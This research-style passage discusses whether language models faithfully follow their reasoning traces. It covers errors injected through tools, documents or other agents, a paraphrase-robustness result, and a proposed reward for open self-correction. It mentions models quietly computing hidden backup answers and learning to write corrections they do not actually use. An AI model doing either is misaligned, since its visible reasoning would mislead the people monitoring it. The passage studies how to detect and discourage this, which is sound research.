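A model that follows whatever its trace contains is easier to correct but also easier to mislead. Jia and Mu point out that wrong steps can enter a trace from outside, through a faulty tool, a retrieved document or another AI agent. Akter and colleagues found that rewording a trace without changing its meaning altered their models' answers less often than before, with the share of unchanged answers on PubMedQA rising from 65.8% to 86.2%. This robustness is useful, but it does not show that the models would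 notice a false total.

Training may be able to discourage hidden backups without discouraging open correction. Akter and colleagues' objective makes the model answer from the broken trace, with no chance to write a correction first. A different reward could let the model keep writing, and penalise a right answer only if the model reached it without acknowledging the error. A model that wrote "604 + 40 is 644, not 654" and continued from there would keep its ability to recover, and both the model and the reader could use the corrected number. Such a reward would still need a check that the model used the correction, because a model can also learn to write corrections it doesn't use.
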